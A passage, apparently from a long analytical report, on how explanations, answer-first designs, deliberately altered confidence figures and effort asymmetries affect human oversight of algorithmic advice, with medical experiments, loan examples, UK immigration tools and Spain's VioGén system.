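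Written reasoning has done better in at least one experiment. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested 101 US radiologists on 20 cases each. One group worked without AI. The others saw output from GPT-4, now an old model, as a single diagnosis, a list of five possible diagnoses, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw the reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw the single diagnosis.

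Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists catch the model's mistakes, but their figures only partly support this. When the model was wrong, radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning adopted its diagnosis 30% of the time, and those who saw the single diagnosis did so 25% to 31% of the time. The list of five was clearly worse, as radiologists adopted its wrong first choice in 63% to 80% of cases. GPT-4 was also right more often when it reasoned step by step (80% of cases, against 75% for the single diagnosis), so that group received better advice. The group's advantage remained when the researchers adjusted for whether the advice was correct. It disappeared when they looked only at cases in which all three formats were right or all three were wrong, although that left out many of the cases where AI could make a difference.

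An explanation may fail because using it takes too much work. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations can reduce overreliance on AI systems during decision-making*, ran five studies with 731 people and found that reliance on the AI varied with the difficulty of the task, the difficulty of the explanation and the money at stake. They suggest that explanations often had no effect in earlier research because the explanations did not make the prediction easier to check. For example, a doctor given a note that points to a potassium result can look up the number in seconds, but a radiologist given a heat map still has to interpret the same X-ray.

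### Answering before seeing the prediction

If people don't study explanations, a designer can try to make them think before they see one. Cognitive forcing interrupts a quick decision as someone is making it. The idea came to AI from medicine, where examples include checklists, diagnostic time-outs and asking a doctor to rule out an alternative. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) argue in *To Trust or to Think* that people seldom examine each recommendation and instead follow or ignore the AI based on their general opinion of how good it is.

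They tested this on 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at photographs of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that was low in them. A simulated AI made suggestions and was wrong a quarter of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately, in some cases with a confidence figure when the AI was unsure. Others used one of three forcing designs:

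- They answered first, then saw the suggestion and could change their answer.
- They waited 30 seconds for the suggestion to appear.
- They saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button.

| Share who picked the right ingredient to replace | No AI | Suggestion and explanation at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| On all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

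Forcing recovered almost half of the accuracy lost to wrong suggestions, but overall accuracy barely changed. The AI was right on three-quarters of the questions, so the table implies that forcing lowered accuracy on those from about 72% to 67%. People who thought harder also rejected more of the good advice. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that answering first works better than the other two. When the AI was wrong on the full task, which included choosing the best replacement, forcing significantly helped only people who enjoy mental effort.

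*Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) makes the more basic criticism that existing forcing designs still explain only the machine's recommendation. A doctor who first suspects heart failure and then sees a prediction of pneumonia gets reasons for pneumonia, but no help judging whether heart failure was right. The paper proposes organising support around the possibilities the person is considering.

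A later variant leaves out part of the explanation so that the user has to work out the rest. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* describes two experiments in which people saw a suggestion with a full explanation, a partial one or none. In the first, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network, and in the second, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar. Partial explanations reduced reliance on wrong suggestions. A careful person can check the answers to both tasks immediately, which is often impossible with a diagnosis.

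Some evidence suggests that order affects doctors' judgements too. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* quotes a researcher, Xu, who found that physicians deferred more to an AI when they saw its recommendation before forming a judgement, particularly when a language model's explanation came first. An early label can also affect how doctors interpret later evidence. Digital Health Insights' *Research suggests that doctors trust AI over evidence* (2026) describes a July 2026 study in which an AI wrongly sorted patients with a fictitious disease into high and low sensitivity to a treatment. The treatment worked equally well in both groups, but doctors judged it more effective in the patients labelled highly sensitive. They made the same mistake in a second experiment, in which the treatment did nothing.

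### Heart sounds and a failing model

*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026), published on 13 November, reports a German trial that tested answering before seeing the AI's answer, while the AI became steadily less reliable. Forty-eight participants each classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The researchers describe them as physicians, though 18 were final-year medical students. All read that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, but the researchers had set its answers by hand so that it was right on 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten. In the last ten, the picture of the heart sound also came from a different recording, as a further sign that something was wrong.

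Half the participants saw the AI's answer before they heard the recording. The other half listened, gave an answer and rated their confidence, then saw the AI's answer and could revise their own.

Accuracy across both groups fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Participants rejected many of the AI's wrong answers, since accepting them all would have left accuracy near zero in the last block. But from the second block onwards, they did worse with the AI than the answer-first group did before seeing the AI's answers. That group's unaided accuracy stayed roughly stable, so the later recordings do not seem to have been harder.

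Overall, the two groups were about equally accurate. In the last block, participants who had answered first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI first. Schlicker and colleagues had predicted the opposite. The gap is uncertain because each group had only 24 people. A rough calculation from the reported spread of scores gives a 95% interval from 2 points in favour of answering first to 27 points against it. The trial is therefore only weak evidence that answering first reduces accuracy, and no evidence that it improves it.

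People who answer before seeing the AI's answer form their own without its influence, but if the AI then disagrees, they still have to decide whom to believe. Participants who answered first became less confident in their unaided answers as the trial went on, although those answers were no less accurate. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% led people to doubt themselves before they doubted the AI. Only six of the 48 mentioned afterwards that the AI had become less reliable, and only 18 did when asked directly about changes.

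Few real systems would fail this quickly or this completely. The blocks came in a fixed order, so tiredness or practice could have affected the results. The last block's result can't be attributed to the AI's wrong answers alone, because the mismatched pictures could also have affected it. Participants had no patient to examine and no other test results, but they also had no competing demands on their attention, and Schlicker and colleagues expect oversight to be harder in a busy clinic.

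A similar order worked better in German breast screening. PRAIM's safety-net alert also came after the radiologist's own judgement, but it marked a specific area to check again, and the model was working as intended. In the heart-sound trial, a disagreement gave participants only the word "normal" or "abnormal" and the same recording to replay. Asking for a person's judgement first seems safer when a disagreement gives them something new to inspect.

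### Who answers for a reassuring explanation

Suppose the biased model predicts pneumonia in an 83-year-old with heart failure, and the heat map highlights the patient's bones. The clinician prescribes antibiotics and misses the heart failure. The hospital could argue that the clinician was shown evidence of the model's fault and accepted the prediction anyway, so the explanation makes a clinician who was misled by the model appear, on paper, to have approved its reasoning.

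That argument is fair only if the explanation gave the clinician a realistic chance of catching the error. In the 2023 experiment, clinicians who saw the heat maps did not do significantly better with the biased model than those who saw none. A hospital may reasonably expect more of its staff if it has trained them to read the maps and checked that they can. Without that training and checking, the hospital and the developer have added a display that makes the prediction more convincing, and they should answer for its effect. Bordt and colleagues warn that explanations can lead people to believe wrongly that a decision was justified or objective. If an explanation raises trust but not accuracy, its design is part of the reason the clinician accepted the prediction.

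Asking for an answer first creates a record of what the person thought before seeing the AI's answer. In the last block of the heart-sound trial, the AI was always wrong and there were only two possible answers, so every participant who switched to the AI's answer gave up a correct one. A hospital's log could show that a doctor did the same with a real patient. The patient's lawyer might cite the log to show that the doctor abandoned the right diagnosis, while the doctor might cite it to show that the AI caused the mistake.

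The log is more useful before anyone is harmed, because a hospital can count how often its staff drop correct answers after seeing the model's. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that hospitals and developers may need to share accountability, since they can monitor a system across many patients while a doctor sees one at a time. Neely (2026), in *A human in the loop is not a control*, argues that an untested review step is only a signature, and that whoever signs is left accountable for the machine's mistakes. He proposes inserting known errors into the work and measuring how many the reviewers catch. A hospital could test its explanations the same way, by showing staff wrong predictions with and without explanations. If staff catch the same share of errors either way, the hospital has no good reason to treat the explanation as a warning that the clinician ignored.

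## Displaying a confidence figure that has been deliberately changed

Explanations and forced pauses are meant to make people weigh a model's prediction more carefully. A designer could instead accept that people weigh predictions badly and change the displayed number to compensate. If a bank's loan officers treat an 80% chance of repayment as if it were 67%, the bank could show them a false figure of 94% so that they decide as they should for an 80% chance.

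### Working out which number to show

The calculation is easiest in odds. An 80% chance of repayment means odds of 4 to 1, because four such borrowers repay for every one who defaults. Suppose an officer has no view of her own about an applicant and starts from even odds. If she gave the model full weight, she would move to 4 to 1. If she gives its log-odds, the logarithm of those odds, only half weight, she moves to the square root of 4, which is 2 to 1, or 67%. To bring her to 4 to 1, the screen has to show 16 to 1, or about 94%. In general,

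displayed log-odds = true log-odds ÷ weight

The table applies this to an applicant whose true chance of repaying is 80%.

| Weight the officer gives the model | Figure on the screen | Chance she arrives at |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 80% | 67% |
| Half | 94% | 80% |
| Quarter | 94% | 67% |
| Quarter | 99.6% | 80% |
| Full | 94% | 94% |

If the bank wants to lend to anyone with at least a 75% chance of repaying, an officer who arrives at 67% will refuse every applicant like this one, although 80 in 100 would have repaid. The changed figure corrects this error. But the last row shows that an officer who takes the changed figure at face value will think the risk of default is 6% when it is 20%.

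### What experiments with changed figures found

The example of the half-weight officer assumes how people use advice. Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, measured how people use it and fitted the display to the results. They recruited people online to answer 32 two-choice questions on one of four tasks: dating a painting, recognising a US city, spotting sarcasm, or guessing someone's income from census data. Participants marked their answer and confidence on a sliding scale, saw the advice on the same scale, and could then move their marker. The advice was an average of earlier participants' answers, standing in for an AI model. It was right about 80% of the time and roughly calibrated.

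People moved their marker after only about half of the advice. The researchers therefore modelled advice-taking in two stages, with one small neural network predicting whether a person would respond at all and another predicting how far they would move. They then searched for the display that would produce the best final answers from these simulated people. If *A* is the log-odds of the original advice, the screen shows the recommended answer with a confidence of

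1 / (1 + e^−(α|*A*| + β))

Here α stretches the confidence and β raises its minimum. Setting α to 1 and β to 0 leaves the confidence unchanged, while raising α to 2 with β still at 0 turns 80% into 94%. With β at 1, no figure falls below 73%. The formula never changes which answer the AI recommends.

The researchers tested the changed figures on new participants, 50 for each task, and randomly assigned each person to the original or the changed display. Accuracy improved on nearly all the tasks. In a further test in the UK, people who saw the changed figures were 8.5 percentage points more accurate in their final answers about paintings and 1.7 points more accurate about cities. The gain was statistically significant across the two countries combined.

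The test conditions favoured the changed display. On the paintings, people were right 64% of the time before seeing advice, and the advice was right 90% of the time, so almost anything that made them follow it more would have helped. Gains were smaller on the two tasks where the advice was right 78% of the time. The participants were not experts, and nobody told them which answers were correct. Vodrahalli and colleagues acknowledge that their AI "can mislead the user" and that the method is not yet suitable for practical use.

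Changing the displayed confidence can also make a model's advice less helpful. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, asked 126 people to identify cities from photographs with help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. Its displayed confidence averaged 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group. Advice raised accuracy by 11.9 points when the confidence matched the AI's accuracy, 7.2 points when it was too high and 6.5 when it was too low. People who saw the inflated figures followed wrong advice more often, 41% of the time compared with 28%. Unlike Vodrahalli and colleagues, these researchers had not fitted the change to people's behaviour. Inflating confidence helps people who rely on a model too little, so a designer needs to measure people's reliance to know whether it will help.

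*Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (Nizri, Azaria and colleagues, 2025) bases its correction on prospect theory, a theory in behavioural economics that people overweight small probabilities and underweight large ones. The formula, like the half-weight rule, turns 80% into about 94%. Participants deciding on loans, or on whether to cancel an outdoor activity because of rain, followed the model more closely when it was calibrated and then corrected. Calibration alone made little difference, and participants did not say they trusted the corrected model more. However, the researchers measured how closely decisions followed the predictions, and following them more closely is an improvement only if the model's predictions are more accurate than the person's own.

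Inflated figures can also affect how well people judge their own certainty. *As Confidence Aligns* (2025) reports that people's confidence in their own answers moves towards the confidence an AI displays. In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), 300 novices judged whether white blood cells were cancerous, practised with a model that was 94% accurate, and then worked without it. Only those who had seen understated probabilities became better calibrated, while those who had seen accurate, and therefore very confident, probabilities stayed as overconfident as before. A display that inflates confidence to improve current loan decisions could therefore leave officers worse at judging how certain they should be.

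### Whether the gain lasts

Vodrahalli and colleagues assumed that people's use of advice stays the same. But officers who see how their loans turn out could discover that the confidence figures were changed. Among 100 borrowers shown as 94% likely to repay, about 20 default, when officers would expect only 6. If the figure shown were 99.6%, they would expect less than one.

Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, tested how quickly people correct for misleading confidence. They showed 200 people a display of moving dots, an AI's claim about which colour had more dots, and the AI's confidence in that claim. Both colours had the same number of dots, so participants could judge whether the AI was right only from its confidence and from the feedback after each of 50 rounds. With an overconfident AI, their accuracy rose from 55% in the first ten rounds to 87% in the last ten. People who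 saw an underconfident AI learned about as well. Learning was much harder when high confidence meant the AI was probably wrong, and 44% of that group never really adapted.

The researchers described each person's reading of the AI with the equation

log-odds that the AI is right = *b* + *w* × displayed log-odds

where *b* is general trust and *w* is the weight given to the displayed figure. Participants began with an average weight of roughly a half, which makes the officer in the example fairly realistic, though they also had some general trust in the AI. In the overconfident condition, *b* fell from 0.62 to −1.9. A displayed confidence of 50%, which people first read as a 65% chance of being right, had come to mean about 13%.

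The loan officer's learning could undo the bank's correction. Suppose she works out that "94%" really means 80%, but still gives half weight to what she now takes to be the model's true estimate. She is back at 67%, as if she gave the displayed figure a quarter weight. To bring her up to 80%, the bank then has to show 99.6%, and if she adjusts again, 99.998%. By that stage an applicant with a true chance of 70% appears at 99.9%, and she can hardly tell that applicant from one with a true chance of 80%. She might also adapt in other ways. Li and Steyvers' participants lowered their general trust but gave more weight to the displayed figures, which in that experiment separated right from wrong answers almost perfectly.

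Their feedback was also immediate, whereas a lender may wait years for a default and gets no feedback on the applicants it refuses. In Li and colleagues' study, only 26% of the people who saw inflated confidence without feedback recognised that it was inflated. The gain is therefore likely to last longest where outcomes arrive late or not at all, but that is also where the bank would have the most trouble checking that its figures still helped.

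### When a recommendation can control a decision

Xu and Dean (2023) also use the example of 80% shown as 94% in *Decision-aid or Controller?*, where they ask how much control a designer could gain this way. They define the designer as having full control if, for every applicant, some recommendation would lead the officer to the decision the designer prefers. The designer lacks full control if the officer has fixed limits, such as never charging a new business less than 10% interest, whatever the model recommends.

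The designer also has to know how the officer responds. Xu and Dean prove that, under fairly general conditions, an algorithm can learn this from past decisions, even if it gave only truthful recommendations at the time. In their main example, records of applicants who looked the same to the officer but received different recommendations are enough. A bank that logs its officers' decisions would probably have many such records.

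These results depend on the assumptions that the algorithm identifies the right decision and that the officer has no information the algorithm lacks. The second assumption did not hold for LendingClub's reviewers.

The same method could offset prejudice. Xu and Dean describe a judge who is more lenient towards women, and two defendants, a man and a woman, who should both receive a decision of 0.4 on a scale where higher is more favourable. The algorithm recommends 0.64 for the man and 0.27 for the woman. The judge then gives both 0.4, but the algorithm has used each defendant's sex to set its recommendation. A British lender that treated applicants this way could face a claim of direct discrimination.

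Xu and Dean show that when an officer knows about the manipulation and wants different outcomes from the designer, precise recommendations stop being credible. The algorithm can then convey only a range, such as "between 60% and 80%". The officer can learn less from it as her aims and the designer's diverge, and in the extreme case it gives the same recommendation for everyone.

The officer's reason for departing from the model therefore matters. An officer who misreads probabilities has the same aim as the bank and might welcome a correction. One who thinks the bank should lend more cautiously disagrees with its policy, and changing the figure overrules her without her knowledge. Xu and Dean call the result "accountability laundering", because the designer gets the decisions it wants while the officer is held accountable for them.

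### Deceiving a professional for someone else's benefit

The argument for changing the figure is strongest from the applicant's side. A creditworthy person can lose a loan because an officer mishandles a percentage, and the officer has no obvious right to make a mistake that harms the applicant. Vodrahalli and colleagues describe their change as a possible nudge that helps people understand what a probability means. "Nudge" also covers the extra work that some government tools impose on officials who reject a recommendation, but those tools do not have to state anything false.

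Philosophers have defended a related practice called epistemic paternalism. Ahlstrom-Vij's *Epistemic Paternalism* argues for interfering with people's inquiries to improve their own understanding, whether or not they consent. According to *Science communication, paternalism and spillovers*, Alvin Goldman's 1991 paper on the subject centres on a judge who keeps certain evidence from a jury. Pritchard's *Epistemic paternalism and epistemic value* is broadly sympathetic to Goldman's position. Croce's *Epistemic Paternalism and Epistemic Authority* gives an example closer to changing a confidence figure, in which a health department makes clinicians use prediction models so that they do not overestimate their own abilities.

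Changing a figure goes further than either example. The judge withholds evidence under rules that lawyers can read and challenge, and the clinicians know they have to use the model, but the officer receives a false figure without knowing it. The term "paternalism" also fits poorly, because the practice mainly benefits the applicant or the bank rather than the officer.

Bullock, in *Knowing and Not-knowing for your own good*, objects to epistemic paternalism more generally. She argues that its defenders face a dilemma over whether improving someone's understanding is valuable because it makes the person better off or for its own sake. In the loan example, it is unclear whether the officer's understanding improves at all, because the officer ends up with a more accurate belief about the applicant but a false one about the model.

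The display is deceptive under the definition in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) because it aims to induce a false belief. Manipulation, as the same work describes it, includes misrepresenting information or exploiting people's biases in ways likely to undermine the autonomy, quality or integrity of their decisions. A well-fitted display might improve the quality of a decision and still reduce the officer's autonomy. London and Heidari (2023), in *Beneficent Intelligence*, count deception as a moral failure when it reduces a person's opportunities to pursue their own ends or exercise practical reason. One of their examples is a developer that obscures how a system performs so that people won't choose an alternative. Similarly, an officer who would ignore a model that was 80% sure loses that option when the screen shows 94% instead.

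The false figure may also reach people it was not designed for. A doctor who reads that a diagnosis is 94% certain may repeat the number to a patient who is deciding about surgery. If the patient believes it, any consent they give is based on a risk of error that is less than a third of the true one.

### Whether the practice survives disclosure

Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularised the word "nudge", borrowed a test from the philosopher John Rawls: an institution should not use a method it would be unwilling to defend publicly. A bank might pass this test by announcing that it adjusts its confidence figures to how officers use them. Under a stricter test, the method must still work on people who know about it.

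In a second experiment, which is relevant to the stricter test, Li and colleagues told another 126 people whether the AI's confidence was too high, too low or accurate, and gave them feedback during practice. Of those with the overconfident AI, 74% now recognised that it was overconfident. This group followed wrong advice less often, but they also trusted the AI's predictions less and rejected more of its good advice, so their results did not significantly improve. Because the participants received both feedback and disclosure, the experiment cannot separate the effects of the two. The researchers also presented the inflated confidence as a fault. Officers might react better if a bank explained the change as a correction for a common mistake.

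*Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* found that altered probabilities helped learners, but it concludes that this does not justify covertly misreporting a model's uncertainty. It sets a workable standard, under which the calibrated figure remains available and any altered figure is identified as altered and serves a stated purpose. A bank could follow this by showing the model's estimate of 80% beside a note that officers tend to give such estimates too little weight.

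Other displays avoid false figures. The message "above 50" improved decisions in Dreyfuss and Hoong's loan experiment, and an officer who later learned the exact score would find that the message was true. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (2026) describes another approach, from Corvelo Benz and Gomez-Rodriguez, for people who have information the model lacks. It calibrates the model's confidence using both the model's inputs and the person's own confidence. The figure then changes with the officer's confidence, but it still matches how often the prediction is right in cases like hers. Given these alternatives, a covertly inflated figure is hard to justify, even where it improves decisions.

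### Control, knowledge and a misinformed officer

Philosophers usually hold that people are morally responsible for an action only if they had enough control over it and knew enough about what they were doing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) illustrates the knowledge condition with a man, John, who presses a wall button and starts a treadmill, making a woman standing on it fall and break her arm. If John reasonably thought the button was a light switch, he seems blameless. According to the entry, to be responsible, a person may need to be aware of the action itself, its moral significance, its consequences and the alternatives.

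Suppose an officer approves a loan after reading 94%, and the borrower defaults and loses their home. She knew that she was approving a loan, that a default would do harm and that she could refuse, but she may not have known how large the risk was. An officer who gave the figure half weight had arrived at the correct 80%, so she understood the risk as well as she would have with a truthful display. An officer who believed the 94% thought the risk was less than a third of its true size. She has a much better excuse, but the bank's records would look the same for both officers.

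The control condition is less clear. Either officer could have refused the loan, but under Xu and Dean's conditions for full control, the designer could have obtained a refusal by showing a different figure. Most philosophers treat control and knowledge as separate conditions. Some, including Alfred Mele and Neil Levy, regard knowledge as part of control, according to the encyclopedia's *Notes to The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility*. On their view, an officer with a false figure also has less control over what she is doing.

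Ignorance does not usually excuse someone who is to blame for being ignorant. John would have a weaker excuse if he had thrown away the gym's instructions unread. An officer would be in a similar position if she ignored a clear notice that the bank adjusts its figures, but not if the bank kept the change secret. The people who chose the display knew the true figure and the intended effect of the false one, so they meet both conditions and should bear most of the responsibility for decisions that depended on the false figure.

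Others may not assign responsibility that way. In an experiment, *Don't blame me* (2026) varied how many actions a person overseeing an AI system could choose from. This changed how responsible participants held the overseer and the system, but did not significantly change how responsible they held the developer.

### Whether the EU ban on manipulation applies

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act prohibits AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques in certain circumstances. The *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* divide the test into three parts: the technique, a material distortion of behaviour, and significant harm. The law firm Wiggin notes that the guidelines are not binding.

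Showing 94% when the model's estimate is 80% could well count as a deceptive technique. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* describes the provision as aimed at manipulation that the individual does not notice, and says it applies even without an intention to manipulate. A bank's good motives would therefore not be enough to exempt it.

The second part of the Act's test requires that the technique appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, and so lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken. The display is meant to change decisions, but the bank could reply that it does so by making the officer better informed about the applicant. That is plausible for the officer who gives the model half weight, but wrong for the one who takes the figure at face value.

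The harm requirement is likely to decide most cases. The distortion must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to, but the harm may fall on another person, such as a refused applicant or a wrongly treated patient. The guidelines treat some covert influence as unlikely to do such harm, and Arthur Cox's *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* lists examples, including subliminal techniques that encourage people to stop smoking. A bank with good evidence that its display reduced wrongful refusals without increasing the number of harmful loans could argue that the display is also unlikely to cause significant harm.

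A hospital that inflated its model's confidence without testing the effect on its own doctors would be in a weaker position, especially if the predictions led to surgery. Li and colleagues' results would give it reason to expect that doctors might follow more wrong advice. Even a display that falls outside the ban could conflict with the Act's separate duties on human oversight, because a person who sees a false figure will find it hard to interpret the system's output correctly.

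## Making disagreement harder than agreement: UK immigration enforcement and Spanish police

A designer can push officials towards a recommendation without misstating anything, by making it more work to disagree than to agree. In the UK, immigration caseworkers must give a reason when they reject a recommendation from a Home Office tool, but not when they accept one. In Spain, police officers can raise the risk score that a program gives a woman who reports domestic violence, but a higher score commits the police to protecting her more closely. Critics say both tools encourage officials to approve the software's output too readily. The public evidence is much better on how the tools work than on how officials respond to them.

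### How extra effort changes a decision

Designers often nudge people with a default, the option that takes effect if someone does nothing. Unequal effort is a similar nudge in which both options require some action, but one requires more.

A simple calculation shows what the extra effort does. Suppose a caseworker values a correct decision at *V* and a wrong one at nothing, and that rejecting a recommendation takes extra work that she values at *c*. If she thinks the recommendation has a probability *q* of being wrong, rejecting it is worth *qV* − *c* to her and accepting it is worth (1 − *q*)*V*. She therefore rejects it only when

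*q* > 1/2 + *c* / 2*V*

If rejecting a recommendation takes no extra work, a decision-maker rejects any that she thinks is more likely wrong than right. If avoiding extra work matters a fifth as much to her as making a correct decision, she has to be more than 60% sure that the recommendation is wrong. With a long queue of cases, avoiding the work might matter four-fifths as much, and then she has to be more than 90% sure.

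This caseworker accepts some recommendations she believes are probably wrong, because rejecting them takes time she needs for other cases. This differs from automation bias, in which she would trust the software too much, so better training about its errors would do little to help. She may also avoid looking closely in the first place, because finding a fault would give her more work.

Requiring people to give a written reason for rejecting the tool's output discourages arbitrary rejections and helps the people who maintain the tool find its mistakes. But a written reason for accepting the output would also be useful, particularly to someone who later wants to challenge the decision.

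### What the Home Office tool recommends

The Home Office tool is called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases, or IPIC. The International Bar Association's *AI, digitalisation and the UK immigration system* calls it "AI-powered" and says its caseload is roughly 41,000 people facing possible removal from the UK. The Home Office says that IPIC is "not trained". Its staff write what they call business rules, which include or exclude cases that meet certain conditions and suggest the next immigration action to consider. Managers can narrow the results to suit their priorities, and the tool then lists the cases in order.

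Nobody has fitted IPIC to past outcomes, so it is not a predictive model in the sense that the hospital and lending models are. It raises the same question about display, though, because a caseworker still receives software's advice about a person and has to decide whether to follow it.

Much of what the public knows about IPIC comes from freedom of information requests. The ICO's *Decision notice* (2024), dated 11 November 2024, describes one dispute over such requests. The requester asked in October 2023 what caseworkers see when IPIC makes a recommendation and how the Home Office trains them to use it. The Home Office refused both requests. It released redacted user guides a year later, after the requester had complained to the ICO.

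*Automating the hostile environment*, an account of the disclosed material by the campaign group Privacy International, reports that officials have to explain a rejection but not an acceptance, and that they can change a rejected recommendation for longer than an accepted one. Under the disclosed manuals, an official accepts a recommendation by clicking a single button, but has to tick boxes giving the grounds and write an explanation to reject one.

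That comparison leaves out some of the work. According to the Home Office, staff who accept a recommendation in IPIC still have to add the action to the main casework systems. If that takes ten minutes and a written reason takes two, accepting could be slower overall. Rejecting may still feel harder at the moment of choosing, because it requires a form rather than a click. The longer period for changing a rejection could also have an innocent explanation, since a rejected case may stay open while an accepted one moves on to the next stage. But an official who accepts too quickly still has less time to notice the mistake.

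### What Privacy International alleges

On 18 August 2025, Privacy International complained to the ICO about IPIC and a related tool. *Complaint against the UK’s automated recommendation tools in immigration operations* summarises the case, and *PI alerts regulator about the use of algorithms by the UK Government* gives more detail. The group calls the extra effort needed to disagree with a recommendation a "design nudge" and argues that it breaches the data protection principle of fairness by discouraging proper scrutiny. It also argues that inadequate human review may make some decisions solely automated in practice.

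The table separates the Home Office's account and the disclosed features from the conclusions that Privacy International draws.

| Point | Home Office account or disclosed feature | Allegation or inference |
|---|---|---|
| Effort | Rejections need an explanation and acceptances do not | Caseworkers accept with little scrutiny |
| Human review | A person reviews every recommendation where a decision would affect a migrant, and there are no targets for accepting or rejecting | Some reviews are too limited to count as human decisions |
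| Scope | IPIC suggests which case to work on, not whether to grant an application or bail | Training materials refer to EU Settlement Scheme cases, bail conditions and deportations, so the tool's role is wider |
| Nationality | Users can filter cases by nationality | The filter may cause direct discrimination |
| Information | People subject to IPIC receive no explanation of how it uses their data | They cannot challenge a decision they don't know the tool influenced |

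The disagreement about scope is partly about what counts as a recommendation. A tool could move a deportation case to the top of the list without advising anyone to deport the person. But the Home Office may act much sooner against someone near the top. The Home Office's own argument for secrecy depends on this effect. It told the ICO that people who knew the rules could arrange to have their cases treated as extremely low priority and so avoid enforcement.

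The filter may also count as profiling even though it was "not trained". Data protection law defines profiling as automated processing that evaluates aspects of a person, and a fixed rule written by an official can do that. The argument about nationality is complicated by the Equality Act, which allows some discrimination by nationality in immigration work when ministers or legislation authorise it. The Home Office would need to show that such an authorisation covers the filter. It faced this problem in 2020, when it withdrew a visa-sorting algorithm under threat of legal action over the algorithm's treatment of certain nationalities.

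The related Electronic Monitoring Review Tool helps officials decide every three months whether a person on immigration bail must keep wearing a GPS ankle tag. According to Privacy International, it produces a "harm score" that sets the minimum time the person must wear the tag, and the reviewer can only accept or reject its recommendation. Computer Weekly's *ICO investigates lawfulness of algorithms used in immigration enforcement* reports that the Home Office used the tool for more than 1,700 reviews over 80 days in 2023, or about 21 a day.

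The complaint is stronger on the harm score than on IPIC's accept button. If the score fixes a minimum period that no one can change, the reviewer has no part in that decision. Officials can reject IPIC's advice, so that part of the complaint depends on showing that the extra effort of rejecting it stops them from doing so. The disclosed documents describe the buttons and forms, but they don't show how many recommendations caseworkers would have rejected if rejecting had taken no more effort than accepting.

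### What the regulator has decided

In the freedom of information case, the ICO accepted the Home Office's description of IPIC, including its claims that the tool makes no automated decisions and does no profiling. It also rejected the requester's argument that the training guide pointed to a wider use. However, the case was about whether the Home Office could withhold the remaining passages, and the ICO held that it could. The ICO did not investigate how caseworkers behaved or rule on whether the tool complied with data protection law.

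Privacy International wants an enforcement notice that would stop the Home Office from processing data with either tool. The ICO had already found against the Home Office over the GPS tagging of migrants, after an earlier complaint from the same group. No ruling on the August 2025 complaint was publicly known by early December 2026. *Automated Discrimination* (Chiusi, 2026), an October paper for the campaign group Open Rights Group, still listed IPIC among the tools in the immigration system and called it opaque.

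The regulator did reprimand the Home Office over another system in November. The ICO's *Home Office reprimanded after personal information failings at UK border* (2026) covers Helios, a border system introduced on 2 October 2024. Previously, border staff had relied on a dedicated team to correct wrong records in real time. Under Helios, whoever owned the original data had to correct it, and staff had no dedicated way to report errors. The Home Office also told staff to leave personal information out of their reports, which made it almost impossible to identify the wrong record. In the first ten days, staff sent 87 requests to the old team, which could no longer act on them. Border officers got a temporary reporting system more than a year later.

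Helios gives no recommendation to accept or reject, so the reprimand doesn't decide anything about IPIC. But in it the ICO held a department responsible for a process that made errors hard to correct. Wrong records could also affect IPIC's recommendations. Privacy International refers to thousands of cases of people listed with the wrong name, photograph or immigration status. A caseworker who sees only the wrong record has no reason to reject a recommendation based on it.

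### From 35 questions to police protection

Police and academics developed Spain's VioGén system to estimate how likely a man is to attack the same woman again. It covers the whole country except the Basque Country and Catalonia, which have their own systems. The BBC's *Police algorithm said Lina was at 'medium' risk. Then she was killed* describes how it works. An officer interviews the woman and answers 35 questions about the violence, the man's access to weapons, his mental health and whether she has left him or plans to. The program then rates her risk as negligible, low, medium, high or extreme.

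The rating affects how the police use their resources:

- **Extreme:** 24-hour police protection until the risk falls.
- **High:** follow-up within a week, and possibly an officer as an escort.
- **Medium:** follow-up by a named officer within 30 days.

Women rated low or negligible have a weaker claim on police time. The officer can raise the rating if it seems too low.

The score can also influence a court. Maria del Carmen Gutiérrez, a judge in Malaga's gender violence court, told the BBC that she uses it as one piece of evidence of the danger to a woman who asks for a restraining order. She sometimes grants an order to a woman rated at low or negligible risk, and sometimes finds no danger to a woman rated at high risk.

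Lina, a woman in Benalmádena, went to the police in January 2025 because her former partner was threatening her. VioGén rated her risk as medium, and a court refused her a restraining order. She died in a fire at her home on 9 February, before the 30-day deadline for a follow-up. Police arrested her former partner. If the rating had been high, an officer would have visited her within a week, but it is unknown whether that would have saved her.

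Raising a rating from medium to high takes little typing, but it gives the police station more work. In Malaga, Chief Inspector Isabel Espejo's officers receive about ten reports of gender violence a day, and VioGén rates nine or ten women a month as at extreme risk, or roughly one for every 30 reports. If officers raised one more report in 30 to extreme, the station would have twice as many women to guard around the clock. The work of protecting these women may therefore discourage officers from overriding a rating, and no change to the screen would remove that work.

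### What the deaths can show

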